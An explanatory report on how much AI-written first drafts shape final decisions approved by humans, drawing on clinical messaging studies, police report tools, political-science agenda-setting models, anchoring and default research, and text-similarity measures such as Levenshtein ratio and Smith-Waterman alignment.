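# How much a first draft determines the final decision when AI writes and a human approves

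## What would it mean for a first draft to decide the outcome?

In many workplaces, an AI system now writes the first version of a document and a person approves it. Doctors answer patients and police officers write incident reports this way. In this report, a first draft is the first full version of a text that a later reviewer can accept, change or reject. The approver is the person whose consent makes the text final, even if they change nothing. The approver formally makes the decision, but the draft may have settled much of it before they start reading, and it is harder than it seems to find out how much.

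The easiest case to picture is a clinician replying to a patient. The patient writes through the clinic's online portal, and software passes the message to a language model (a program trained to produce text) with some facts from the medical record. A draft reply appears on the clinician's screen, and the clinician can start from it or from a blank page. Hospitals already use such tools routinely. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) covers 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent before and after Columbia University Irving Medical Center switched one on in December 2024.

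Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that a team there compared AI drafts with clinicians' actual replies, then analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The drafts often differed from the replies. In one example from Patient Care Online (2026), a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that her nausea would not go away. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

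### Three questions about one draft

Someone who asks whether a draft like that "decided" the reply could mean any of these:

1. How many of the draft's words are still in the final text? The answer is the draft's text survival.
2. Does the final text still have the draft's verdict, recommendation or operative terms? The answer is its decision survival.
3. Would the same approver have decided differently if the draft had been different? The size of that difference is the effect of the draft.

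A draft's decision can survive or change regardless of how many of its words are kept. Suppose a physician opens the draft about diet, keeps the greeting, the sympathetic opening and the closing line, and replaces one sentence with the question about pregnancy. The decision has changed, although most of the words remain. Another physician might find the draft long-winded, delete all of it and type two lines telling the patient to eat smaller meals, which is still the draft's decision.

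We can't tell the effect of the draft from either story. Perhaps the second physician would have thought of diet anyway. Or perhaps the idea came from the deleted text, and a draft that raised pregnancy would have led to a reply about pregnancy. Anyone who has kept the draft and the final version can work out text survival and decision survival by comparing them. The effect of the draft is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the draft been different. It is the only causal measure of the three, and usually the one people have in mind when they worry that human approval has become a formality.

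A draft may also influence a reply without being used, because a clinician can read it, adopt its main point and then write the reply from scratch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* describes a hospital system where staff used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. That figure limits how much AI wording reached patients, but the drafts may have influenced more of the replies than that.

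### An invented example with 200 files

To test whether a first draft changes the decision, a researcher can randomly assign drafts to many similar files, since an approver who has already decided on a file can't judge it afresh.

Here is an invented example. A licensing office has 200 similar applications, and an AI system drafts a decision on each. For 100 of them, picked by lot, the draft recommends approval. For the other 100 it recommends refusal. Officials who know nothing of the lottery review the drafts, edit them as they see fit and sign. They approve 80% of the applications whose draft recommended approval, and 35% of those whose draft recommended refusal. Chance alone determined which file got which draft, so the two piles should contain about equally strong cases, and the drafts are the only systematic difference between them. Hence:

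effect of the draft = 80% − 35% = 45 percentage points

An effect of zero would mean that the draft did not matter, because officials would have approved the same share of files whatever it recommended. An effect of 100 would mean that officials followed the draft on every file. The effect of 45 means that, of every 100 files, officials would approve 35 and refuse 20 whatever the draft recommended, and would follow the draft on the other 45. This assumes that no official ever goes against a draft just to be contrary.

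Decision survival in the same office is quite different. Officials followed 80 of the approval drafts and 65 of the refusal drafts, or 145 out of 200 (72.5%). But officials who never read the drafts would still have matched about half of them, because a lottery split the recommendations evenly between approval and refusal. The 72.5% therefore overstates the share of cases that the draft settled.

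Outside an experiment, the gap can be much wider. A competent drafter recommends approval for the strong files and refusal for the weak ones. If officials working without a draft would have reached the same verdict in 95 out of 100 files, decision survival could be 95% even though the draft changed none of the decisions.

The measure compares one draft with another, so it doesn't show how either compares with no draft. If the officials would have approved 60% of the files unaided, the favorable draft raised approvals by 20 percentage points and the unfavorable one lowered them by 25. The result also depends on the files. Officials will resist a bad recommendation more easily on a clear-cut case than on a borderline one, so an effect measured on one kind of case may not carry over to another.

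Comparing cases where people used the draft with cases where they did not is a risky substitute for assigning drafts at random, because people choose which drafts to use. Yesil reports that at Columbia, turnaround time was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool to write a reply, yet introducing the tool was associated with an 8.6% rise in turnaround time overall. Clinicians may well have used drafts for messages that were quick to answer anyway, in which case part of the 29.5% is due to the messages rather than the drafts. Studies that compare decisions instead of turnaround times face the same problem.

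### Why a low edit rate proves little

Most organizations don't assign first drafts by lottery. They may track how often humans edit the AI's drafts, but people can interpret a low edit rate however they prefer, as a sign that the AI writes well or that the humans have stopped paying attention.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a hospital study, found that clinicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft used about 86% of its words in the message they sent. One explanation is that the drafts were good, and the clinicians read them carefully, found little to fix, and would have caught a bad one. Another is that the clinicians hardly read them. The edit rate is the same in both cases, but the effect of the draft could be close to zero in the first and close to 100 points in the second.

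A less obvious explanation is that the drafter anticipated what the approver would accept. A junior lawyer who knows that a partner strikes out every adverb stops using adverbs. The partner then has none to strike out, though the partner's taste has shaped the draft. Something similar can happen with AI drafts when staff adjust the model's instructions to suit its readers. In the hospital system with the 19.4% usage rate, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that such refinements raised use from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians. If the new instructions brought the drafts closer to what physicians wanted, physicians gained influence over the text while appearing to intervene less.

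Scholars of parliaments are familiar with this difficulty. A parliament that passes the government's bills almost untouched may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so powerful that ministers never send it a bill it would dislike. Econometricians and philosophers of science call this observational equivalence, which means that two theories predict the same thing about everything anyone can observe. For this reason, when Gava, Jaquet and Sciarini (2020) compared about 1,700 Swiss bills before and after parliament dealt with them in *Legislating or rubber-stamping?*, they accounted for the government anticipating parliament's objections.

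In political science, the argument goes back at least to 1982, in a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American regulator for consumer protection and competition. Critics called the FTC a runaway agency and pointed out that Congress rarely held hearings on regulators' work. Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that hearings would also be rare if Congress firmly controlled the agency, because hearings are a punishment for agencies that stray. They argued that the more effective this "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to use it. Their article does not use the phrase "observational equivalence". Their longer 1983 paper applied the idea to independent and controlled bureaucracies, if the unsigned student notes in Wikisum's *Bureaucratic discretion or Congressional control* are right.

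If counting interventions cannot separate the two theories, the 1982 article proposes looking for something on which they disagree. An agency under congressional control should change course when the politics of its overseers change, and an independent one should not. Weingast and Moran used an advocacy group's ratings of senators to gauge support for consumer activism, and compared them with the FTC's choice of cases between 1964 and 1976. When the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had higher ratings, a larger share of the agency's cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law. This is good evidence against full independence, though it concerns a single agency, and a shift in public mood could have moved senators and regulators together.

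Sweden offers a stronger test. Swedish ministers often begin work on a law by appointing a commission of inquiry, which writes a report with concrete proposals. An election may come before the report is finished, so a report ordered by a left-wing minister can end up before a right-leaning parliament. *Parliamentary Control of Ministerial Policymaking* (Holmgren and Dahlström, 2024) tracked which of these reports the government later cited in a bill, from 1975 to 2022. When the distance between the responsible minister and the median legislator grew by two standard deviations (a large shift), the likelihood of a citation fell by about a third. The government was dropping unwelcome proposals before parliament had any official role, so a count of parliamentary amendments would miss them. Holmgren and Dahlström cannot tell whether the minister, the cabinet or the prime minister dropped them.

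Anticipation is real, at least among politicians. To detect it in any pairing of drafter and approver, one can change the approver and see whether the drafts change. Measuring the draft's effect on the decision requires a different experiment, in which one changes the draft and sees whether the decision changes. An edit rate can't detect anticipation or measure the draft's effect.

A visible edit can also mislead, since the person who makes a change is not always the person who wanted it. In Britain, J. A. G. Griffith found in 1974 that many of the government's amendments to its own bills answered earlier proposals from members of parliament outside the government, according to an LSE blog post. Russell, Gover and colleagues later studied who has influence in *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, using 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills. Attributing each change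 to whoever formally proposed it would credit ministers with concessions that others had won from them.

### What bills, contracts and agency documents can add

This report approaches AI drafting through parliaments mainly because their drafts are on record. Legislatures publish bills as introduced and as passed, and many agencies publish a draft for comment and then the final version. Contracts are a partial exception, since negotiating drafts usually stay private, but companies disclose many signed agreements, and lawyers tend to build a new agreement on an old one. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of early and late texts.

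AI drafts are often not kept. Axon, a police equipment company, sells a tool called Draft One that drafts police reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that the tool does not save its drafts. The officer copies the text into the report, and the original disappears when the window closes. Axon has said that this is "by design". Without the original, nobody can calculate even how much of the draft's text survived in the final report. California has since taken the opposite approach with Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 10, 2025. According to Police1, the law requires a disclosure on every page of an AI-assisted police report and obliges departments to preserve the original AI draft. EFF explains that keeping the draft lets judges, defense attorneys and auditors see which portions the officer wrote and which the computer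 wrote.

The comparison with human drafting has weak spots, and most of them suggest that AI drafts get less scrutiny. A minister wants a policy and a lawyer works for one side of a deal, so readers of their drafts know to look for a slant. A language model has no party or client, so the approver has less reason to look for one, though the draft may still have it. Several people also review a bill over months, and some of them are hostile to it, whereas the only person who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient may be a clinician with minutes to clear an inbox. If 90% of the draft's wording survives, that is therefore weaker evidence of scrutiny for the reply than for the bill, and it is harder to rule out that nobody really read the text.

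The causal question, though, is much easier to study in AI drafting than in legislation. No government will introduce one version of a bill to half of parliament and the opposite version to the other half. But a language model can write two opposed drafts of the same case in seconds, and a researcher can randomly choose which one the approver sees.

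## Why would a reviewer leave a draft as it is?

Sometimes a reviewer leaves a draft as it is because nothing needs fixing. Approval is more puzzling when the reviewer would also have approved a rather different draft.

Research on voting, forecasting, psychology and contracts suggests four reasons a reviewer might leave a draft as it is. First, whoever writes a proposal has some power over people who can only respond to it. Second, the reviewer may have good grounds to trust the draft. Third, seeing the draft may distort the reviewer's judgment. Fourth, the reviewer may not be checking it carefully. All four could apply in the same office, but they imply different things about when a draft matters.

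### The power to propose

In the 1970s, Oregon school boards that wanted to spend more than a legal limit needed approval from local voters. The voters could accept or reject the board's budget but couldn't propose their own. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power this gives the agenda setter, their term for whoever writes the proposal.

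Suppose every possible decision sits on a scale from 0 to 100, and people dislike an outcome more the further it is from their ideal. The approver's ideal is 50 and the drafter's is 90. If the approver rejects the draft, the status quo of 20 remains. That is 30 points from the approver's ideal, so they will accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 points away. The drafter proposes 80 and gets it. The approver is no better off than under the status quo, despite having a veto and understanding the situation perfectly.

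The drafter has power because the fallback is bad. If the fallback were 40, the approver would accept nothing above 60, but if it were 10, the drafter would get the full 90. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more money voters will approve for the new one, even if a cheaper bridge would suit them better. For a clinician reviewing an AI draft, the fallback may be that the patient gets no answer that day.

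Before 1987, if voters in an Oregon school district rejected the proposed budget, the fallback budget was often zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let these districts spend at least as much as they had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

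Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, each tailored to the status quo left by the last vote. Under fairly broad conditions, the setter gets their favorite outcome whatever the initial status quo. This requires several voters who want different things, so that the setter can assemble a new majority each time. A lone approver can always refuse, so they never have to end up worse off than at the start.

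Most people who approve AI drafts can also edit them. Suppose that rewriting the draft costs the approver as much as 10 points of distance from their ideal. The cost includes working out what the text should say as well as typing it. The approver can now get 50 by paying 10, so they will leave any draft between 40 and 60 alone and rewrite the rest. The drafter who wants 90 can get only 60:

highest draft that goes through = approver's ideal + the smaller of (distance to the status quo, cost of rewriting) = 50 + 10 = 60

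If rewriting cost 30 points or more, the right to edit would be worthless and the drafter could get 80 again.

A draft can shift the final decision even if the drafter has no goal of its own. A language model presumably isn't trying to move the decision to 90, but its draft might come out at 57 because of its training or the wording of its instructions. If the approver wants 50, the draft is 7 points off. Fixing it would take effort that the approver minds as much as being 10 points off, so they leave it. They would also have left a draft at 43, so the draft alone can make a 14-point difference to the final text. If a thousand drafts all come out at 57, the office's decisions end up 7 points from what its staff want, although no single draft was worth correcting.

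On this account, the reviewer leaves small leans in place and removes large ones. A draft at 57 stays at 57, but a draft at 75 becomes 50, so the smaller lean has more influence on the final decision. The draft should also matter more when rewriting takes a lot of work, or when sending nothing would be very bad.

### Justified reliance

An approver may also keep a draft because it is probably better than what they would have written. Forecasters face a similar choice when they combine two predictions of the same thing. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger (1969) with the standard method, which picks the weights that minimize the variance of the combined forecast's error.

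Take an official who must set a fine, with an AI draft that suggests an amount. The official's own estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the draft's have errors with a standard deviation of 5. If the two sets of errors are independent, the best weight on the draft is

10² / (10² + 5²) = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

So the official should move four fifths of the way from their own figure to the draft's. The standard deviation of the result is then about 4.5, slightly lower than the draft's and much lower than the official's. The official will change the draft only a little, which is the best they can do with the information they have.

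The calculation assumes that neither source is consistently too high or too low. If the draft is always 6 points too high and the official doesn't know it, the official gives it a weight of 0.8, and the final fine is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points too high, so human review removes only 1.2 points of the bias. Even an official who knew that the drafts were off by 6 points, but not in which direction, should give them a weight of about 0.62, which would leave 3.7 points of the bias in the fine.

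Relying on the leaning draft is still more accurate than ignoring it. The typical error (root mean square) is about 6.6 points, including the lean, compared with 10 for the official alone. But the official's own errors go both ways and mostly cancel out over many fines, while the lean pushes every fine up. An office that relies on the draft could therefore set fines more accurately on average and still treat people more harshly overall.

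Independence is a strong assumption too. An official who learned the job from the same guidance that the model uses, or who read the draft before thinking about the case, will share some of its mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the draft becomes

(100 − 0.5 × 50) / (100 + 25 − 2 × 0.5 × 50) = 75 / 75 = 1

At that point the official's opinion adds nothing, so they might as well sign. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the general rule that the weight on the less accurate source turns negative once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 5/10 here.

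Real approvers rarely know any of these numbers. Weights estimated from a short track record often do worse than a plain average, according to the same paper. An official who averaged their own figure with the draft's would let 3 of the 6 points through.

If reviewers leave drafts unchanged mainly because they have good reason to rely on them, novices should follow drafts more than experts do, and everyone should follow a drafter with a good record more than one with a bad record. A reviewer who learns that a draft was chosen by lottery should ignore its recommendation completely.

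### Anchoring and defaults

Numbers that people know are meaningless can still influence their estimates. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull toward a number that one has just considered.

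*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten) gathered 2,601 effect sizes and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for publication bias (journals' tendency to print positive results). Effects appeared smaller, or absent, when the number was random, as with the wheel, or measured a different kind of thing from the one being estimated. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

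Some of the bolder claims about anchoring have failed. Researchers once reported that a number could anchor people who simply saw it, without being asked to think about it. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* rejects that claim and notes that Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020. The mechanism is also uncertain. One theory is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, so hurrying them should strengthen anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect of time in four studies with 898 people, and in two of the studies they found no anchoring at all.

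*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* is more useful for thinking about drafts because it varied the conditions in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Anchoring was stronger when people had something else on their minds and when the anchor was more extreme. It was weaker when the anchor was less informative and among people who felt they knew the subject. Incentives made little or no difference, although the evidence Schley and Weingarten collected suggested that incentives reduce anchoring.

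An AI draft that proposes a fine or a prison sentence should be a strong anchor, because it gives a number for exactly what the approver has to decide. But that also makes it reasonable to give the number some weight, so it is hard to say how much of its influence is bias. Nearly all of the anchoring research concerns numbers, and it may not apply to a draft that recommends a diagnosis or a legal argument.

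Research on defaults is closer to the yes-or-no case. A draft on the screen is much like a default, the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. In the best-known experiment, from 2003, Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that 82% chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default. Measured as in the licensing example, the effect is 40 percentage points, but almost all of it comes from the default of not donating. White also cites Madrian and Shea's 2001 study of a company retirement plan, which 86% of new employees joined when enrollment was the default and 50% when it was not.

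*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely. Ten of the 58 datasets showed no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option.

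Jachimowicz and colleagues also asked why defaults work. People may take the default as advice from whoever set it, want to avoid the effort of switching, or feel that the default is already theirs and that changing it would be a loss. Taking it as advice is a form of justified reliance if the adviser deserves trust, and avoiding effort is the same motive as avoiding the work of rewriting. Only the sense of ownership is clearly new. Defaults worked better in studies where advice or ownership seemed to play a role. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Real institutions have made switching much harder, as Chile did when it replaced a checkbox for opting out of organ donation with a notarized statement.

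The size of default effects is disputed. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed a large collection of studies of "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented. For the group that includes defaults, their correction cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, and they called the remaining evidence inconclusive. Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias among default studies alone and found, if anything, that large effects were missing. Because Maier and colleagues grouped defaults with other interventions, their result lowers confidence in the figure of 0.68 but doesn't provide a corrected figure for defaults alone.

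Default effects can also fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed employees at nine companies that introduced automatic retirement saving. Extrapolating from the first year suggested that it raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the long-run increase was only 0.6%. This was partly because employees who hadn't been enrolled automatically caught up on their own, and partly because people changed jobs and cashed out their savings. In a wider set of 21 plans that raised contributions over time by default, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. The effect of a draft has less chance to fade, though, because a saver can change their mind every month, while someone who signs a refusal letter may never look at it again.

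If reviewers leave drafts unchanged because of anchoring or a sense of ownership, a draft should still influence a reviewer who knows it is worthless and could change it without effort or penalty. It should have less influence on reviewers who settle on an answer before they see it.

### Limited attention and delegated work

In the cases so far, the approver has read the draft, but an approver with a full inbox has to limit the time they spend reading.

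Suppose that checking a draft properly takes 5 minutes and catches every mistake, and that a missed mistake creates an hour of extra work for the approver later. If one draft in ten contains a mistake, skipping the check adds 6 minutes of work on average, so the approver checks every draft and no mistakes get out. If the AI improves until only one draft in fifty contains a mistake, skipping the check adds only 1.2 minutes on average. The approver then stops checking, and 2% of the final texts contain a mistake, up from none when the AI was worse. This is sensible for the approver, but the patient or applicant affected by a mistake may lose far more than an hour.

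Requiring more review can make this worse. In the 1970s, members of Congress proposed reviewing every federal program from scratch at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that committees swamped with reviews might become lax about programs that most members would never end, and that agencies could then ask for more money than before. Staff who must approve every AI draft might likewise sign off on many of them with little scrutiny.

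Busy approvers can look for shortcuts. Lupia (1992) modeled voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and aren't sure what the agenda setter wants. These voters can look for an endorsement from someone they trust, or infer something from someone's decision to bear the cost of getting the proposal onto the ballot. An AI draft costs almost nothing to produce, so an approver can infer very little from its existence.

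Approvers often work on someone else's behalf, which affects where they spend their effort. In big corporate deals, executives and bankers agree on the price and a few other essentials. Lawyers then settle most of the remaining points, often with little input from anyone else, according to Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley (2022) in *Contractual Evolution*. Bargaining takes time, and Badawi and de Fontenay (2019), in *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?*, suggest that the side that didn't write the draft may fight only over the terms its client will notice and accept much of the rest. If bargaining took no time or effort, many economists would expect the two sides to reach the same terms whoever wrote the first draft, because both gain from fixing a wasteful clause.

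The same could happen inside an office. If managers see response times and complaints about tone, staff will reply quickly and fix the tone. Limited attention therefore predicts that approvers will correct what is easy to see or what their boss cares about, but miss a slant in an obscure clause of the same document. It also predicts that they will leave drafts unchanged more often late in a busy day than on a quiet morning.

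### What would tell the four apart

A researcher can separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with randomly assigned drafts and changing one condition at a time. Each row of this table gives one change and what should happen to the draft's effect if a single explanation fully accounted for it.

| Change | Power to propose | Justified reliance | Anchoring and defaults | Limited attention |
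|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers learn that a lottery chose the draft | Small leans still go through | Disappears | Shrinks, but some remains | Shrinks, as approvers check more |
| Rewriting becomes effortless, but reading does not | Disappears | Stays the same | Mostly remains | Stays about the same |
| Approvers note their own answer before seeing the draft | Changes little | Stays the same | Shrinks | Shrinks |
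| The draft leans further | Grows, then collapses once a rewrite is worth the cost | Grows in proportion | Grows | Depends on how visible the lean is |
| The lean moves to an obscure clause | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Grows |

No single row is decisive. An approver who has good reasons to rely on a draft may stop trusting it when it leans too far, and the draft's effect would then drop sharply, just as it would if rewriting became worth the effort. Having approvers write down an answer before seeing the draft could reduce anchoring, or it could just make them read the file. Several rows together are more informative. For example, if the effect remains both when approvers know the draft was chosen by lottery and when rewriting takes no effort, neither trust nor the effort of editing can fully explain it.

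A researcher can run a weaker version of the last test on existing documents by comparing prominent and obscure terms within the same agreement. Badawi and de Fontenay did this with merger agreements. They argued that anchoring should affect a fee at least as much as it affects a complicated clause, but found the drafter's advantage mainly in terms that clients tend to leave to their lawyers.

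## How is the survival of a draft measured?

To measure text survival, researchers usually have software compare the draft with the final text and return a score. They can choose from many scores, which may disagree completely about the same edit. Suppose a permit office starts from this invented ten-word draft:

"The office grants the permit for two years from today."

One reviewer changes "two" to "ten". Another keeps every word but swaps the halves: "For two years from today the office grants the permit." The first edit makes the permit five times as long, while the second leaves the decision as it was. Four common measures give these results:

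| How much of the draft survives | "Two" becomes "ten" | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its words still present, in any order | 90% | 100% |
| Share of its word pairs still present | 78% | 89% |
| Levenshtein ratio | 90% | 0% |
| Share of its ten-word sequences still present | 0% | 0% |

By the Levenshtein ratio, the reviewer who changed nothing of substance rewrote the whole sentence.

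### Words, sequences and edits

The simplest scores count the words that two texts have in common and ignore their order. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a data science fellowship's tool for finding copied text in American state bills, gives the example of "I kicked the ball" and "kicked the I ball", which such a score treats as identical. Two texts about the same case also share many words even if neither writer saw the other's work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of security analysts with an AI assistant, found that reports the analysts wrote from scratch still scored about 50% against the AI's draft. A score of 50% can therefore mean that none of the draft survived.

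Counting sequences of words takes some of their order into account. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so the permit sentence has nine 2-grams (word pairs) and one 10-gram. *ROUGE* (2004), a software package for grading computer-written summaries against human ones, counts overlapping n-grams along with other kinds of word overlap. Long sequences are good evidence of copying because they rarely match by chance, but small edits can break them. An editor who changes every tenth word keeps 90% of the draft but leaves no 10-gram intact.

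Edit distance measures how much work it would take to turn one text into the other. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that does it. A program finds this number by filling in a grid, with the draft's words along one side and the final text's words along the other. Each cell holds the cheapest way to turn the draft up to that word into the final text up to that word. The program works it out from three neighboring cells, which correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, or moving on by one word in both texts (free if the words match). The last cell gives the distance for the whole text. Researchers often divide it by the length of the longer text, as *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) does, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a ratio:

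Levenshtein ratio = 1 − (edits needed / words in the longer text) = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9

Some programs count characters instead of words, and some count a substitution as two edits, so ratios from different studies may not be comparable.

Swapping the halves of the permit sentence scores zero because Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. The program has to delete five words and reinsert them elsewhere, which makes ten edits in a ten-word sentence. Moved text also inflates the count in real laws. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) compares two versions of the act that set up Socrates, a European Union education program. The Levenshtein distance was 1,768 edits, largely because a list of possible activities had moved from one article to the next. The paper's own algorithm, which recognizes moved passages, counted 396.

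Hermansson and Cross also compared both algorithms with human judgment, using 20 European laws in which other researchers had identified 525 substantive amendments by hand. Across 60 pairs of documents, Levenshtein distance explained 73% of the variation in the number of amendments, and the new algorithm explained 84%. In a test on German bills, the number of edited words explained only 26% of the variation in how many articles human coders had marked as amended, because coders counted an article once whether parliament had changed three words or a thousand. Counting the articles with more than 25 edits instead raised the figure to 87%, but Hermansson and Cross had chosen that threshold because it fit best.

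Edit distance is also a fair guide to effort. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) timed four accounting experts correcting the same 200 AI answers. Levenshtein distance correlated at 0.68 with editing time. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found the same correlation among volunteers who edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. The accountants could paste from reference notes, and a measure that treats a pasted passage as a single step correlated more strongly with editing time (0.81) once Devatine and Abraham included the notes in the comparison.

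Edit distance doesn't measure the time an approver spends reading a draft without changing it. It can also misrepresent what an editor did, because it counts the fewest changes that would turn one text into the other. *Style as a Confound* (2026) therefore adds up the characters that professional editors deleted and inserted, and divides the total by the length of the original.

All of these measures treat a paraphrase as new text. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, so it gives credit for different words that mean similar things. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses BERTScore as a sign of whether the information matches and Levenshtein distance as a sign of editing effort. BERTScore is a sensible choice when reviewers rephrase a lot, but it averages over the whole text, so changing "two" to "ten" in a long permit would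 hardly change the score.

### The index for Swiss bills

For their comparison of Swiss bills before and after parliament dealt with them, Gava and colleagues used word pairs. Their dissimilarity index runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no word pair in common:

dissimilarity = 1 − M11 / (M11 + M01 + M10)

M11 is the number of word pairs that appear in both versions, M01 is the number parliament added, and M10 is the number it removed. If the versions share 10 pairs and parliament added 1 and removed 1, the index is 1 − 10/12, or about 0.17.

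Gava and colleagues tested whether the index tracks important changes by comparing it with human coding of 100 bills. The coders sorted the changes into five levels: none, formal (rewording only), minor, medium (a change in how the bill pursues its purpose) and major (a change in the purpose itself). Bills with higher scores tended to have more important changes, and word pairs predicted the coding better than single words or sequences of three to five words.

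The published estimates imply that a bill scoring 0.17 has roughly a 30% chance of a change that coders would call at least minor, and a 5% chance of one they would call medium or major. At about 0.45, a medium or major change is as likely as not, but coders would still see nothing beyond rewording in about one bill in eleven. The index is therefore useful for comparing large groups of bills, but much less so for judging a single bill. Short texts are a particular problem, as one very short bill scored 0.83 even though parliament had made only minor modifications.

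### A share of which text?

The Swiss index treats additions and removals alike. It is 0.5 if parliament keeps a whole bill and doubles its length, and also if it strikes out half the bill and adds nothing. Yet all of the draft survives in the first case and only half in the second. Text survival is the length of the shared text divided by the length of the draft. Dividing by the length of the final text instead gives the share of the result that came from the draft.

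Comparing a draft directly with the final document can greatly overstate how much of the draft survived if both contain text from the same form. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) studied a company's bid for a public contract in Australia or New Zealand. An AI system drafted answers on a form containing the buyer's questions and instructions, and a person worked from that draft to produce the submitted bid. The completed draft and the submitted bid overlapped by 38.8%, but 26% of the 10-grams in the submitted bid were already in the blank form, so much of the overlap was the buyer's own wording.

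After excluding the form's text, Yu and colleagues found that 20.5% of the human's answer text was shared with the AI draft, while 7.9% of the AI's answer text had survived. Both percentages describe the same shared passages, but they differ because the AI wrote about 2.6 times as much answer text as the company submitted (20.5 divided by 7.9). Someone could therefore cite the higher figure to show that the draft mattered or the lower one to show that the human was in charge.

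Survival also varied by answer. The median answer kept 1.2% of the draft, and 9 of the 44 kept between 20% and 50%. None of the AI's text survived in the pricing answers, where the system leaves a placeholder for a person to fill in. These figures probably underestimate how many words survived, because a light edit can break every 10-gram in a sentence. They also come from one editor and one bid.

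The shared 20.5% very likely came from the draft, rather than from both writers knowing the same company. Yu and colleagues also compared answers for another contract, where the staff had submitted their bid before the AI system existed and the system later drafted answers to the same form without seeing theirs. Apart from the form's text, the two sets of answers had eight 10-grams in common, which rounds to 0.0%.

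This is close to a causal finding about wording, but it doesn't extend to decisions. The eight matches included a price and a data-handling policy, which both writers had taken from the same company material. A bidder without a draft might have promised the buyer the same things in different words.

### Finding a borrowed passage in a long document

Local alignment finds the best-matching passage anywhere in two texts, which helps when a researcher doesn't know which draft a text came from, or when the draft became a small part of something much longer. DSSG points out that if a lobbyist writes one page of a 900-page bill, that page is hard to find by comparing whole documents.

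The usual method, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, comes from genetics, where it matches stretches of DNA. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied it to about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures. Each matching word adds 3 points, each mismatch subtracts 2, and each gap, where one text has an extra word, subtracts 3, with a smaller penalty per word for longer gaps. The running score resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so unrelated text before or after a matching passage doesn't lower that passage's score.

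One of their examples pairs a bill from Alaska with one from North Carolina. Both contain "is amended by adding", and a few words later both contain "compact for a balanced budget". In between, Alaska has "new sections to read: article 6" and North Carolina has "a new article to read: article 80". The whole passage has 13 matching words, two mismatches and one gap:

score = 13 × 3 − 2 × 2 − 3 = 32

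The five-word phrase about the budget matches exactly but scores only 15 on its own, so the algorithm returns the longer passage, including the differences. A search for exact 10-grams would have found no match here.

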